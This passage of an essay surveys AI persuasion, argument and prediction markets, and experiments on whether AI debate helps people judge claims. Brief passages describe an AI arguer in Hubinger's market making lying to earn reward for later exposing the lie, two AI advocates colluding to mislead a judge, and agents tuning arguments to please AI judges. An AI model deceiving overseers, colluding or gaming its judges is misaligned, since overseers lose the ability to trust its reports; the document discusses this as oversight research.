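An AI system can make persuasion easier without solving the hardest cases, as long as it finds good selections of evidence faster than a team of lawyers can. Wojtowicz points out that some selections were always easy to find, since anyone with enough scattered data can cherry-pick the results on one side. In harder cases, the need for skilled labour has limited how many people could persuade and how often, and AI weakens that limit.

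AI systems make it easier for honest advocates to search for arguments too. The quarry's opponents can use the same software to find whatever the company left out, so the theorem by itself does not favour either side. But liars may gain more. The case for a true claim is often easy to put together because most of the facts support it, while a misleading case takes careful selection. If so, the effort of searching used to hinder liars more than honest advocates.

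### Who supplies the arguments

In *Sophistry on steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) worries about AI systems that offer genuine reasons for conclusions their operators sincerely hold. He sets aside lies and malicious users. He also does not expect AI to become irresistible. Like Barnes, he thinks that people are naturally wary of being misled, and he cites Mercier and Sperber's work on this.

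McKenna finds nothing irrational in changing one's mind because of a good argument from a chatbot. He is more troubled by who supplies the arguments. The Sophists of ancient Greece sold their skill in argument, and in the unflattering modern sense of the word a sophist will argue for anything. A language model resembles a sophist in this respect, but its operator can produce thousands of them in minutes. His argument about what he calls the "marketplace of arguments" goes roughly like this:

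1. People cannot think of every good argument on an issue themselves, so they reason well only if the arguments in circulation fairly represent each side.
2. AI systems can produce far more arguments than people can, and the quantity makes up for any loss of quality.
3. Building and running these systems takes so much money and expertise that only a few companies can do it.
4. Whoever produces most of the arguments largely determines which ones the public hears.
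5. A few companies could therefore decide how well each side of an issue is represented, even if they mean well.

McKenna leaves the fourth step implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. The claim about cost is the weakest. Only a few companies can build a leading model, but almost anyone can use one. A student with a free chatbot can generate a hundred essays in an afternoon. Some developers, including Meta, also publish models that people can run on their own computers. Barnes even thought AI might help views that lack skilled writers. She noted that American journalists and academics are more left-leaning and less religious than the public, so populist movements have had trouble finding people to argue their case.

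A better version of the argument concerns the companies that supply AI rather than the people who use it. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* quotes researchers who point out that AI companies could gain power even if both sides of a contest had equal access to the best systems, because the companies could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The researchers also think falling costs could help groups with few resources. But to dominate debate by restricting their models, the companies would have to lean in the same direction. If one company's model won't argue for a position, people who support that position can use a competitor's model or download one that will.

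Producing arguments also doesn't ensure that people read them. Ten thousand posts that repeat one point still contain only one argument, and readers have little time. McKenna compares persuasive AI to the handful of technology companies that already control much of what people see online. That comparison supports his case better than the cost of building a model does, because those companies choose what reaches readers.

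His last argument is that persuasive AI can erode trust even when the campaign using it has a good purpose. Suppose health officials use persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine because more than 95% of people need to take it. People who doubt the vaccine will see the software as a weapon and may campaign against it. Each such dispute would make more people suspicious of AI arguments in general. Officials could agree to use the technology only for true claims, but the two sides disagree about which claims are true.

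### When being convinced stops being evidence

This suspicion may be justified. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper in the University of Cambridge's repository, assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within the lifetimes of people now alive, and that such AI may not be reliably truthful because training a system to tell the truth is technically difficult. If both assumptions hold, people lose much of their justification for beliefs they formed by listening to arguments.

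Philosophers call the problem undercutting defeat. Someone who sees a wall that looks red has reason to think it is red, but less reason after learning that a red lamp is shining on it, because a white wall would look red too. The lamp weakens the evidence that the wall is red without being evidence that it is white. Similarly, if AI can make a convincing case for anything, finding an argument convincing is only weak evidence that its conclusion is true, but this is no reason to think the conclusion false.

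A calculation shows how this happens. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. Take 1,000 disputed claims, of which 200 are true, and suppose that a reader hears a convincing case for some of them. The numbers below are invented:

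| Cost of making a case | True claims with a convincing case (of 200) | False claims with a convincing case (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a convincingly argued claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 (80%) | 160 (20%) | 4 | 50% |
| Lower | 180 (90%) | 360 (45%) | 2 | 33% |
| Very low | 192 (96%) | 640 (80%) | 1.2 | 23% |
| None | 200 (100%) | 800 (100%) | 1 | 20% |

Suppose that when good arguments are hard to produce, hearing one raises the chance that a claim is true from 20% to 50%. Once they take no effort to produce, every claim has one, so hearing one leaves the chance at 20%. Even if no argument is stronger than before, a reader who has not noticed the change will still put the chance at 50%.

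The table also assumes that AI helps false claims more than true ones, because many good cases for true claims already existed. If AI were convincing only when it was right, the ratio would rise. So far, AI's persuasiveness seems to come partly from evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations with an AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories and found that facts were a key part of the effect.

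Failing to find a convincing case for a claim can still be informative. In the third row, 8 true claims and 160 false ones lack a convincing case, so a claim that even a very capable AI cannot defend has about a 5% chance of being true. But only 168 claims in 1,000 lack a convincing case, and in the last row none do. Few people will look for such failures anyway. The Cambridge paper predicts that persuasive AI will encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. A machine that supplies those reasons on request makes this easier.

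In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) described a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of accepting a conclusion when the argument for it was valid. Alexander defended people who lack this skill. Historians reject Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten chronology of the ancient world, but when Alexander read it, he found it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that bad arguments about ancient history convinced him as much as good ones, and that he should ignore both and trust the experts.

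That policy protects a reader from propaganda, but it can also make them miss good arguments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that people may become more stubborn and more sceptical of arguments once anyone can use many AI systems to argue and lobby for even the wildest falsehoods. The same paper suggests that AI could also discover important new truths, and a public that has stopped listening to arguments would be slow to accept them. de Wynter and Yuan (2026) found some sign of growing caution, in that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. This caution is only useful if it makes people more critical of bad arguments than of good ones.

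Ignoring arguments may not defeat the propagandist either. People still have to believe somebody, and those who cannot judge arguments may fall back on loyalty, as Benquo suspected. A good rebuttal would then do little damage to a movement that already has its followers' trust. Alexander chose to trust professional historians, who can check an argument against texts and excavations, but someone else might choose a preacher or a favourite podcaster.

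Defenders of open contest reply that comparing the arguments for and against a claim can be informative even when hearing only one is not. Suppose AI has produced a case for and against each of the 1,000 claims, and every case is convincing on its own. A reader who studies both finds the case in favour stronger for 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, which is 140 true claims and 240 false ones. A claim therefore has a 37% chance of being true if the reader finds the case for it stronger, and about a 10% chance if not, compared with 20% before the reader studied either case.

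This doesn't always work. Alexander read both sides and agreed with whichever he had read last. He might have done better if the two sides had narrowed their dispute to a single inscription that he could look up. A case can also look stronger because its side has better AI. Suppose the people promoting these claims are richer than their critics and can pay for better AI, so that the case in favour looks stronger 70% of the time whether or not the claim is true. Then 140 true claims and 560 false ones win, and a winning claim again has a 20% chance of being true.

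## Markets that make advocates bet on their arguments

A propagandist who argues for a falsehood usually loses nothing when the falsehood is discovered. People who hold the third view think this is the main problem to fix. They argue that contests between advocates help an audience when advocates lose something for being wrong and something other than eloquence decides who was wrong. A roofer's promise that a roof will last twenty years means more if he has to replace it for free when it leaks.

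Prediction markets apply this idea to forecasts. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 70%. A trader who believes her own propaganda and bets on it loses money to better-informed traders. According to Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), earlier research found that such prices predict outcomes at least as well as methods such as polling experts. But a prediction market needs an event to settle bets, and many of the questions advocates argue about never produce one.

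### Betting on what a judge will conclude

Christiano designed his wagers for disputes such as whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Alice and Bob have both studied the question, and both want to convince a judge who lacks their knowledge and time. Before hearing their arguments, she asks each to bet on whom she would agree with if she heard them out. If either refuses, she can treat the dispute as settled.

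The judge learns more from the odds Alice and Bob accept. Alice might risk $100 to win $50, a bet that breaks even on average if she has a two-in-three chance of winning the argument. If Bob takes the other side, both of them put Alice's chance at about two in three, and the judge can use that figure without hearing the case.

Bob may be just as confident as Alice, though, and also willing to risk $100 to win $50. They cannot both have a two-in-three chance, so the judge can make the same bet with each of them and profit from their disagreement:

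| Who convinces the judge | Alice | Bob | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | wins $50 | loses $100 | gains $50 |
| Bob | loses $100 | wins $50 | gains $50 |

She gains $50 whoever wins. The money pays for her time and gives her no reason to favour either side.

The judge would learn little from very small bets, because Alice would happily waste a few cents for a chance to change the judge's mind. The judge therefore keeps raising the stakes until one advocate backs down or the judge's guaranteed profit is large enough to pay for a hearing. If a hearing takes $200 worth of the judge's time, each advocate has to risk $400 to win $200.

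If each advocate is 80% sure of winning, each expects to make $20 on the original bet, but together they are certain to lose $50. Christiano points out that they would do better to look up the answer together or ask an expert first, and bring the judge only what they still disagree about.

So far, betting has only saved the judge from hearing some cases. Christiano expected that letting the advocates bet on parts of an argument would spare the judge more work. His example is a dispute about how many trees there are in North America. Alice and Bob give separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, then for the land east and west of the Mississippi, and so on until they disagree about a single hill. The prime-counting debate could also narrow down a lie this way, but in Christiano's scheme the liar has to bet at every level.

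The judge settles each smaller dispute by deciding which of two rival claims would be the more helpful summary for the main argument. She uses what she has learned during the argument but interprets the words as she would have at the start. If Bob says that an algorithm is "efficient", he cannot win by explaining later that computer scientists use the word in a special sense.

In a long argument with many bets, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of the judge's time. At the start, she hands out enough points to cover the total time she is willing to spend. An advocate who runs out can make no more claims. To keep luck from deciding the outcome, he suggests limiting each bet to about 1/√N of all the points when there are N similar claims. With 100 claims and 600 points, the limit is 60 points per claim, so the advocates can stake a total of 6,000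 minutes of checking even though the judge has only 600. They have to be careful about every claim because she might check any of them.

One commenter on the 2020 repost, cousin_it, objected that the final odds would depend heavily on which advocate was richer and could better afford the risk. Christiano replied that an advocate only has to risk as much as the judge's time is worth, because that is enough to get a hearing. If one side cannot afford even that, the judge can give it a budget of minutes.

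cousin_it also worried that on questions with more than two possible answers, Alice and Bob might work together to mislead the judge, which would be especially frightening if both were AI systems. Christiano agreed that the scheme works only if one of the experts argues for the truth. Two advocates who both want a false "yes" would defeat it even on a yes-or-no question, much as two sellers of high-radiation scanners would both keep quiet about the radiation. He was counting on there being some experts who argue for the truth because it is the truth.

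Another reader, Sebastian Marshall, said that he would not offer 80-to-1 odds even on something he was 99% sure of, because a thoughtful opponent's willingness to take the bet would suggest that he had made a mistake. If careful experts hold back for this reason and reckless ones do not, judging experts by the odds they offer will make the reckless ones look better than they are.

### Events and opinions

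Christiano makes clear that Alice and Bob are betting on what the judge will believe rather than on the minimum wage itself. This greatly affects their incentives.

Suppose a city is planning a bus lane and two markets open, each selling "yes" and "no" shares for 50 cents that pay $1 if right. The first pays according to whether bus journeys are faster a year later. The second pays according to whether a panel of judges, after reading everyone's arguments, concludes that the lane will work. A traffic engineer has noticed a badly placed junction and gives the lane a 30% chance of working. She also knows the judges like bus lanes, and thinks there is a 70% chance they will say yes.

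| What settles the market | Her best bet | Chance that it pays | Expected profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured journey times | No | 70% | 20 cents |
| The judges' opinion | Yes | 70% | 20 cents |

She makes money from what she knows about the junction in the first market and about the judges in the second. Once she owns "yes" shares in the second market, she also has a reason to write an essay that argues for the lane without mentioning the junction. The essay can't change the result of the first market, because it can't make the buses faster, but it can sway the judges. If it raises the chance of a "yes" verdict to 80%, her expected profit in the second market rises to 30 cents.

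The second market might still reward honesty if the judges were good enough. If a clear explanation of the junction would cut the chance of a "yes" verdict to 10%, she would make more by buying "no" shares and explaining it, with an expected profit of 40 cents. A market settled by opinion is therefore about as trustworthy as the people or models whose opinion settles it, and the stakes don't correct a bias that the judges share.

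Settling a market by events doesn't remove every reward for persuasion either. The engineer could buy "yes" shares in the first market, publish her misleading essay, and sell to the people it convinced before anyone measures the journeys. But unlike readers of an ordinary essay, those buyers would lose money on average, which gives them a reason to be suspicious.

### Paying speakers for moving a price

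The economist Robin Hanson, who devised one of the standard rules for running prediction markets, suggested using them to find people worth listening to. In his contests, speakers take turns on stage while the audience bets on a question whose answer will be known later. Each speaker earns money according to how much information the market prices gain during their turn. Two speakers could have equal time, as in a debate, or speakers could bid for each slot. The highest bidder would usually be the person who expected to add the most information.

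A market that pays speakers for reducing uncertainty can penalize those who correct mistakes. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit at a price of 50% and about 0.72 bits at 80%, so a speaker who moves the price from 50% to 80% is credited with 0.28 bits. If the next speaker exposes a mistake in that argument and the price returns to 50%, she is charged 0.28 bits and loses money for the correction. It is safer to wait until the outcome is known and reward only moves toward it. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the first speaker would then gain 0.68 if the event happened and lose 1.32 if it did not, and the second speaker's gains and losses would be the reverse.

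In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a method for training AI that uses a similar reward, which he called market making. One model predicts what a human will conclude about a question after reading a series of arguments. A second model writes the arguments and is rewarded for changing the first model's prediction in either direction. Suppose the first model gives a 60% chance that the human will call a food additive safe, and the second model cuts this to 30% by citing a report of liver damage in rats. The second model is rewarded for the 30-point change. It earns another reward if it then points out that the rats ate a thousand times the normal dose and the prediction rises again. Training ends when the second model can't write anything that changes the prediction, and people then use the first model alone to answer questions.

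A stable prediction should therefore take account of every argument that might have changed the human's mind, while a debate covers only the cases for two positions. The method works only if the second model optimizes only for its next move. If it planned ahead, it could release its information in small pieces, or tell a lie now to earn points for exposing it later. One critic doubted that the process would stabilize, because a model that earns nothing once the prediction is right would do better to vary its arguments unpredictably. Market making also aims at a person's opinion, and Hubinger accepted that a human might still find some false argument more convincing than any true one.

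Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with 16 language models, all of them well behind the best models of 2026. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. A second copy of the same model then argued for whatever would shift the probability most. This continued until the first copy had given ten judgements or its last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the average change in accuracy between the first answer and the last, in percentage points:

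| Models | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | General knowledge | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| GPT (5) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama (4) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(The paper prints an average of −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but its figures for the five models average −0.3.)

Individual models differed widely from the averages. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost more than 3 points on the everyday dilemmas. Most of the Llama family's gain on misconceptions came from a single model. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

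The experiment had no human judge, so these results provide little evidence about whether market making would protect one. The questions all had known answers, and the researchers assumed that the arguing model was acting in good faith. They also measured gains against the model's first answer, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the model more time to think, even without an opponent.

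### Sites that take bets on arguments

Several developers have built public argument markets, all of which use AI models as judges. An earlier version of the instructions for argue.fun, the betting site for AI agents, required a stake of at least 1 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. Winners split the losing side's money, and any bounty that outsiders had added, in proportion to their bets. If an agent had bet $10 of the $100 on the winning side, with $300 on the losing side and a $20 bounty, it got back its $10 plus $30 from the losing side and $2 from the bounty, or $42 in total. If the AI judges could not agree, everyone got their money back.

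An agent that bet $10 and wrote nothing also received $42. Everyone who bets on a side benefits from a good argument for it, but only the writer does the work. The best strategy may therefore be to wait until just before the deadline, read both sides and bet on the one the judges will probably prefer. Agents lose money for being wrong, but the site counts an agent as wrong when a majority of language models disagree with it. Before betting, an agent could show drafts of its argument to the same kinds of model and keep rewriting until they agreed. The instructions include commands for looking up how many agents have bet and how much they have bet, but don't give the totals themselves.

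Ravioli, a site aimed at people, uses an AI to score every argument for logic, factual accuracy and fallacies, according to *Ravioli*, a launch post by Wolfman, one of its two founders. Users play for free, earn the site's currency by trading and exchange it for prizes, so they lose time and points on a bad argument but no money. When Wolfman wrote the post, the site was two months old and still in testing. He put the average visit at 13 minutes but didn't give the number of visitors. On Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new products, the page *Ravioli* showed one follower. This is weak evidence of low interest, since the site's users may never visit that page.

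Chainlink's *TrialByFire*, a hackathon project, separates betting from arguing. People stake a cryptocurrency on a question, such as whether the law should recognise online collectives as legal entities. After the deadline, AI advocates argue both sides and an AI judge gives a verdict. A rich bettor therefore cannot win by hiring a better advocate. But bettors who know something useful have no obvious way to tell the judge, and bettors still make money by predicting its verdict.

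### Betting on a pile of evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) try to make opinion matter less on questions that no event will settle. They pay traders for evidence as well as for bets, and the evidence determines the result. Their main example is the question of which AI model is better at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer.

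*Markets That Explain Themselves*, an explanation from Gensyn, which employs some of the researchers, describes a hypothetical market where people bet on which of two models is better at reviewing contracts. A lawyer submits a clause that one model misreads and the other gets right, and she earns money for it without betting on either model. Someone who can't judge legal arguments can still count how many clauses each model got right.

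Traders may hold back evidence that hurts their bets. As Hossain and colleagues point out, traders in an ordinary prediction market cannot affect the outcome, so their beliefs about the event match their beliefs about the payout. When their own evidence helps decide the payout, those beliefs can differ.

The proposed remedy is to choose the winner partly by chance. Each model's probability of winning is proportional to e^(θ/τ), where θ is the share of test questions it got right and τ is a number called the temperature. Suppose one model got 60% right and the other 50%, and a trader could widen the gap to 20 percentage points by hiding some questions:

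| Temperature (τ) | Better model's chance with all the evidence | Its chance after the trader hides some | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 1 | 52% | 55% | 2 points |

A high temperature leaves little to gain from hiding evidence, but it also makes the payout close to a coin toss, so the market price no longer clearly shows which model is better. Gensyn accepts this and says people should read the answer directly from the collected evidence. In this view, the bets mainly raise money for research.

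The market still needs a judge to reject faked evidence. In this design, a language model decides first, and anyone who disagrees can stake money on a challenge. Gensyn calls the judging model a single point of failure and concedes that traders with money at stake will search hard for its weaknesses. The design also works better for evidence that is quick to check, such as a contract clause, than for a large set of studies on the minimum wage, which a judge has to weigh. Advocates can then go back to trying to sway the judge.

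### Who decides that an event has happened

Even a market about an event needs someone to report the result. The prediction site Polymarket sends disputed results to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. In March, the market paid out as if Ukraine had agreed, although it had not yet done so.

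In systems like this, the winning vote is the final outcome, even if it contradicts the facts. That creates an opportunity for fraud. When everyone can see that an event did not happen, "yes" shares may cost one cent. Someone who bought 100,000 of them for $1,000 and then controlled the vote would receive $100,000.

Liu and colleagues propose that voters put up deposits, which they lose if a more trusted reviewer finds that they voted for a false result. Controlling a vote must require deposits worth at least as much as the fraud could earn. Voters also need payment for checking the evidence. From past Polymarket and UMA data, the researchers estimated that for 99% of the markets their system would accept, this payment would be at most about $120 under ordinary assumptions and less than $500 if checking were expensive. The plan still depends on an honest reviewer at the top.

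Some disputes are about words instead of facts. Gensyn, which has a rival system to promote, cites a 2025 Polymarket dispute over whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, the result changed from yes to no during nine days of argument. Everyone could see what he was wearing, so traders were betting on what the voters who settled the market would call it. Most bets on elections and football matches avoid this problem because few people dispute the result. Advocates who want events to test their claims have to word them precisely enough that the result is just as clear.

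### Whether money can move the price

A propagandist with enough money could treat losing bets as an advertising cost. If newspapers report a market's estimate of a candidate's chances, her supporters might pay to raise it from 60% to 65%. Hanson thinks such people make prices more accurate. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, he replies to the worry that oil and coal companies would corrupt a market on climate change. If they push the price of a share worth 70 cents down to 50 cents, anyone who knows its value can buy it and expect to make 20 cents. A million dollars spent at that price would earn $400,000 on average, which would pay for a lot of research. Traders who expect manipulation therefore have a reason to learn more and bet more.

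*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model of manipulation in prediction markets. When other traders don't know which price manipulators want, the manipulators' average target price has no effect on the market, and greater uncertainty about their aims can make prices more accurate on average. Hanson warns that this is not guaranteed. The traders who correct the price also need their bets to be settled by an event, so that they are eventually paid for being right. If a judge's opinion settles the market instead, a manipulator who persuades the judge loses no money for being wrong.

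History mostly supports him. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Rhode and Strumpf studied attempts to move the prices of American election bets, going back to the markets that operated on Wall Street from 1880. They later concluded that almost every attempt moved prices at first, but that prices soon returned close to their earlier levels. Laboratory experiments also support him. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some traders to mislead people who were using the prices to make forecasts. The traders tried, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

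Those manipulators lost their own money when they made bad trades. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that restraint. Eight traders bought and sold a share worth either 100 or 0, and each had a private clue that was right two times out of three. Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate from all eight clues combined. Another session added one manipulator at a time, who knew the true value, held a third of the money, and earned more the further onlookers' guesses were from that value. The correlation fell to 0.02, so onlookers could learn almost nothing from prices.

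Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each kind. But a government or a wealthy campaign might also not care about its trading losses. If it can outspend all the informed traders, Hanson's argument fails, because they run out of money before the price recovers.

Manipulating a small market may not take much money. Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet with its own currency. They randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone, skipping any market where this would have cost more than the equivalent of $2. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at about 10 points and was still 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

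A 5-point shift may have lasted because it looked plausible. Other traders can take a price change as a sign that someone knows something, and adjust their own beliefs towards it. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and more comments, and where another forecasting site offered its own estimate of the same event. The average market in the study had only 27 traders when the researchers bet. New argument markets on obscure questions are likely to be small too, so a few dollars could make a claim look widely believed.

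Even unsuccessful manipulators can do harm if people know about them. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using market prices. When the managers suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies, even in markets that nobody had manipulated.

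## Whether hearing two AI advocates helps people judge correctly

Betting can discourage careless claims, but someone usually still has to decide which advocate was right. To test how well people do this, researchers ask them to judge questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges do not. The judges hear two advocates, one or none, and the researchers count the correct verdicts. Judges usually choose between two answers, so those who guess will be right about half the time.

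### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, then showed both to judges who had not read the whole passage. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although short extracts selected from the passage did. In a second experiment, the two sides also replied to each other, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

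A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could see only the passages of the story that an advocate quoted. When the advocates were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, where the lone advocate defended a wrong answer in half the sessions. If the two formats worked equally well, a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even ideal judging would reach only 92.5%. Some judges were much better than others, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them.

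The difference seems to come from what a lone advocate can leave out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Suppose the question is why a captain in a story turned his ship around. He complains about the weather on the first page, but much later he admits to his brother that the storm was an excuse and he had lost his nerve. A consultant who has to defend "because of the storm" will quote the first page. The judge has no reason to ask about a brother she has never heard of, but an opponent who has read the story will quote the confession.

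A quotation from a story works like the facts in Milgrom and Roberts's hospital example, which advocates could withhold but not invent. The judge can rely on the quotation even if she distrusts the advocate who chose it.

The advantage disappeared when Michael and colleagues replaced the human advocates with AI models. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies, not a significant difference. The models, now several generations old, quoted less than half as much of the story as the human advocates did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. They were also much worse than people at making a wrong answer convincing, so a judge who heard only one of them was less likely to be misled.

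*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a different result with better AI advocates. People who judged debates between AI models answered questions about a story correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor any arguments. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer. This held at every confidence cutoff the researchers used to discard less certain verdicts. With debate, judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right.

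A gain of 28 percentage points is very large, but the judges in this experiment had almost no other information. Only the advocates had read the story, so every genuine quotation told the judges something new. A debate can reveal less when the judge has the same information as the advocates. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with AI judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

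The reading experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that debate helps when advocates have evidence the judge lacks and cannot fake it. But in most public disputes, an advocate can quote a bad study as easily as a good one.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closer to such disputes. They surveyed 650 Americans about the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks, and picked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, argued over three rounds that the claim was true while another argued that it was false, and the judge could question either copy. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy,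 which defended the correct verdict about half the time.

The evidence was much less trustworthy than quotations from a story. The researchers gave the models reliable articles that supported the correct verdict and misinformation that supported the wrong one. The models could cite either kind, and the judges could not look up the original sources.

Each judge gave a verdict before and after the arguments. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

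| Judges | Format | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 | +5.0 |
| All | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 | −1.4 |

Debate outperformed consultancy by 10 points overall, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points among sceptics, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

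Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about 7 points more accurate, so the table does not show that it works better on people with mainstream views. The groups differed in their response to consultancies, where a single advocate argued: mainstream judges became less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics who went on to see debates were already 2.7 points ahead of those who went on to consultancies, which is more than half of the final 4.7-point gap between them. Rahman and colleagues tested directly whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's views, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

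The experiment is also weaker evidence about strong beliefs than its design suggests. Sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, probably because many of the claims had little to do with what the two camps disagree about. Someone who distrusts vaccines may have no view on how long droplets from talking stay in the air. Results could differ for claims that sceptics reject on principle. These figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper. In that version, only AI judges assessed a second set of claims, about climate change.

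Rahman and colleagues also measured whether people knew how far to trust their own verdicts. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, so lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and someone who always says "50% sure" scores 0.25. After consultancy, in which people heard a single advocate, the average was 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50%. After debate, the average was 0.231, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and people who said they were more than 80% sure were still clearly overconfident.

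### Little-known technologies

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments on subjects that, unlike COVID-19, few people know well, including exascale computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic airliners. The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4o. Their advantage was that they knew more than the judges, not that they had a hidden document to quote from. The researchers had told the judges not to look anything up.

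In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one advocate argued, correctly, that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so restricted an existing market. The other argued that the government had paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. Both stories are plausible to someone who knows little about the subject. But the first advocate could point out that the Concorde had carried paying passengers, and a reader who remembers it can use that fact to choose between them.

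Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Among the 80 people who questioned a single advocate instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's improvement is unlikely to be luck, but it is less impressive than it looks. The group began well below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. It also finished only 7.6 points above guessing, and with 92 people, the group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. On final scores alone, debate leads consultancy by 8.8 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in four.

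Comparing how people changed their minds gives debate a stronger result:

| Format | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 | 18 |

Hearing a single advocate changed more minds than hearing a debate did, but about equally often toward the right answer and the wrong one. People were no more accurate after hearing a single advocate, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. After a debate, average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

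Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after the correction. All three groups became more accurate, which makes it more believable that debate helps with such questions. But the 16-point rise was the largest of the three, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit spreads to related topics. They had 89 people read a debate on one question about a technology, then tested them on a related question. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it.

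That result is inconclusive. People answered different questions before and after, so the second set may have been easier. The final score was not significantly above 50%, and the corrected p-value was 1.0, the highest possible. The paper's argument for transfer is that people who answered the related question did about as well as those who answered the debated question. But the uncertainty around that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the study could not easily distinguish a large loss from none.

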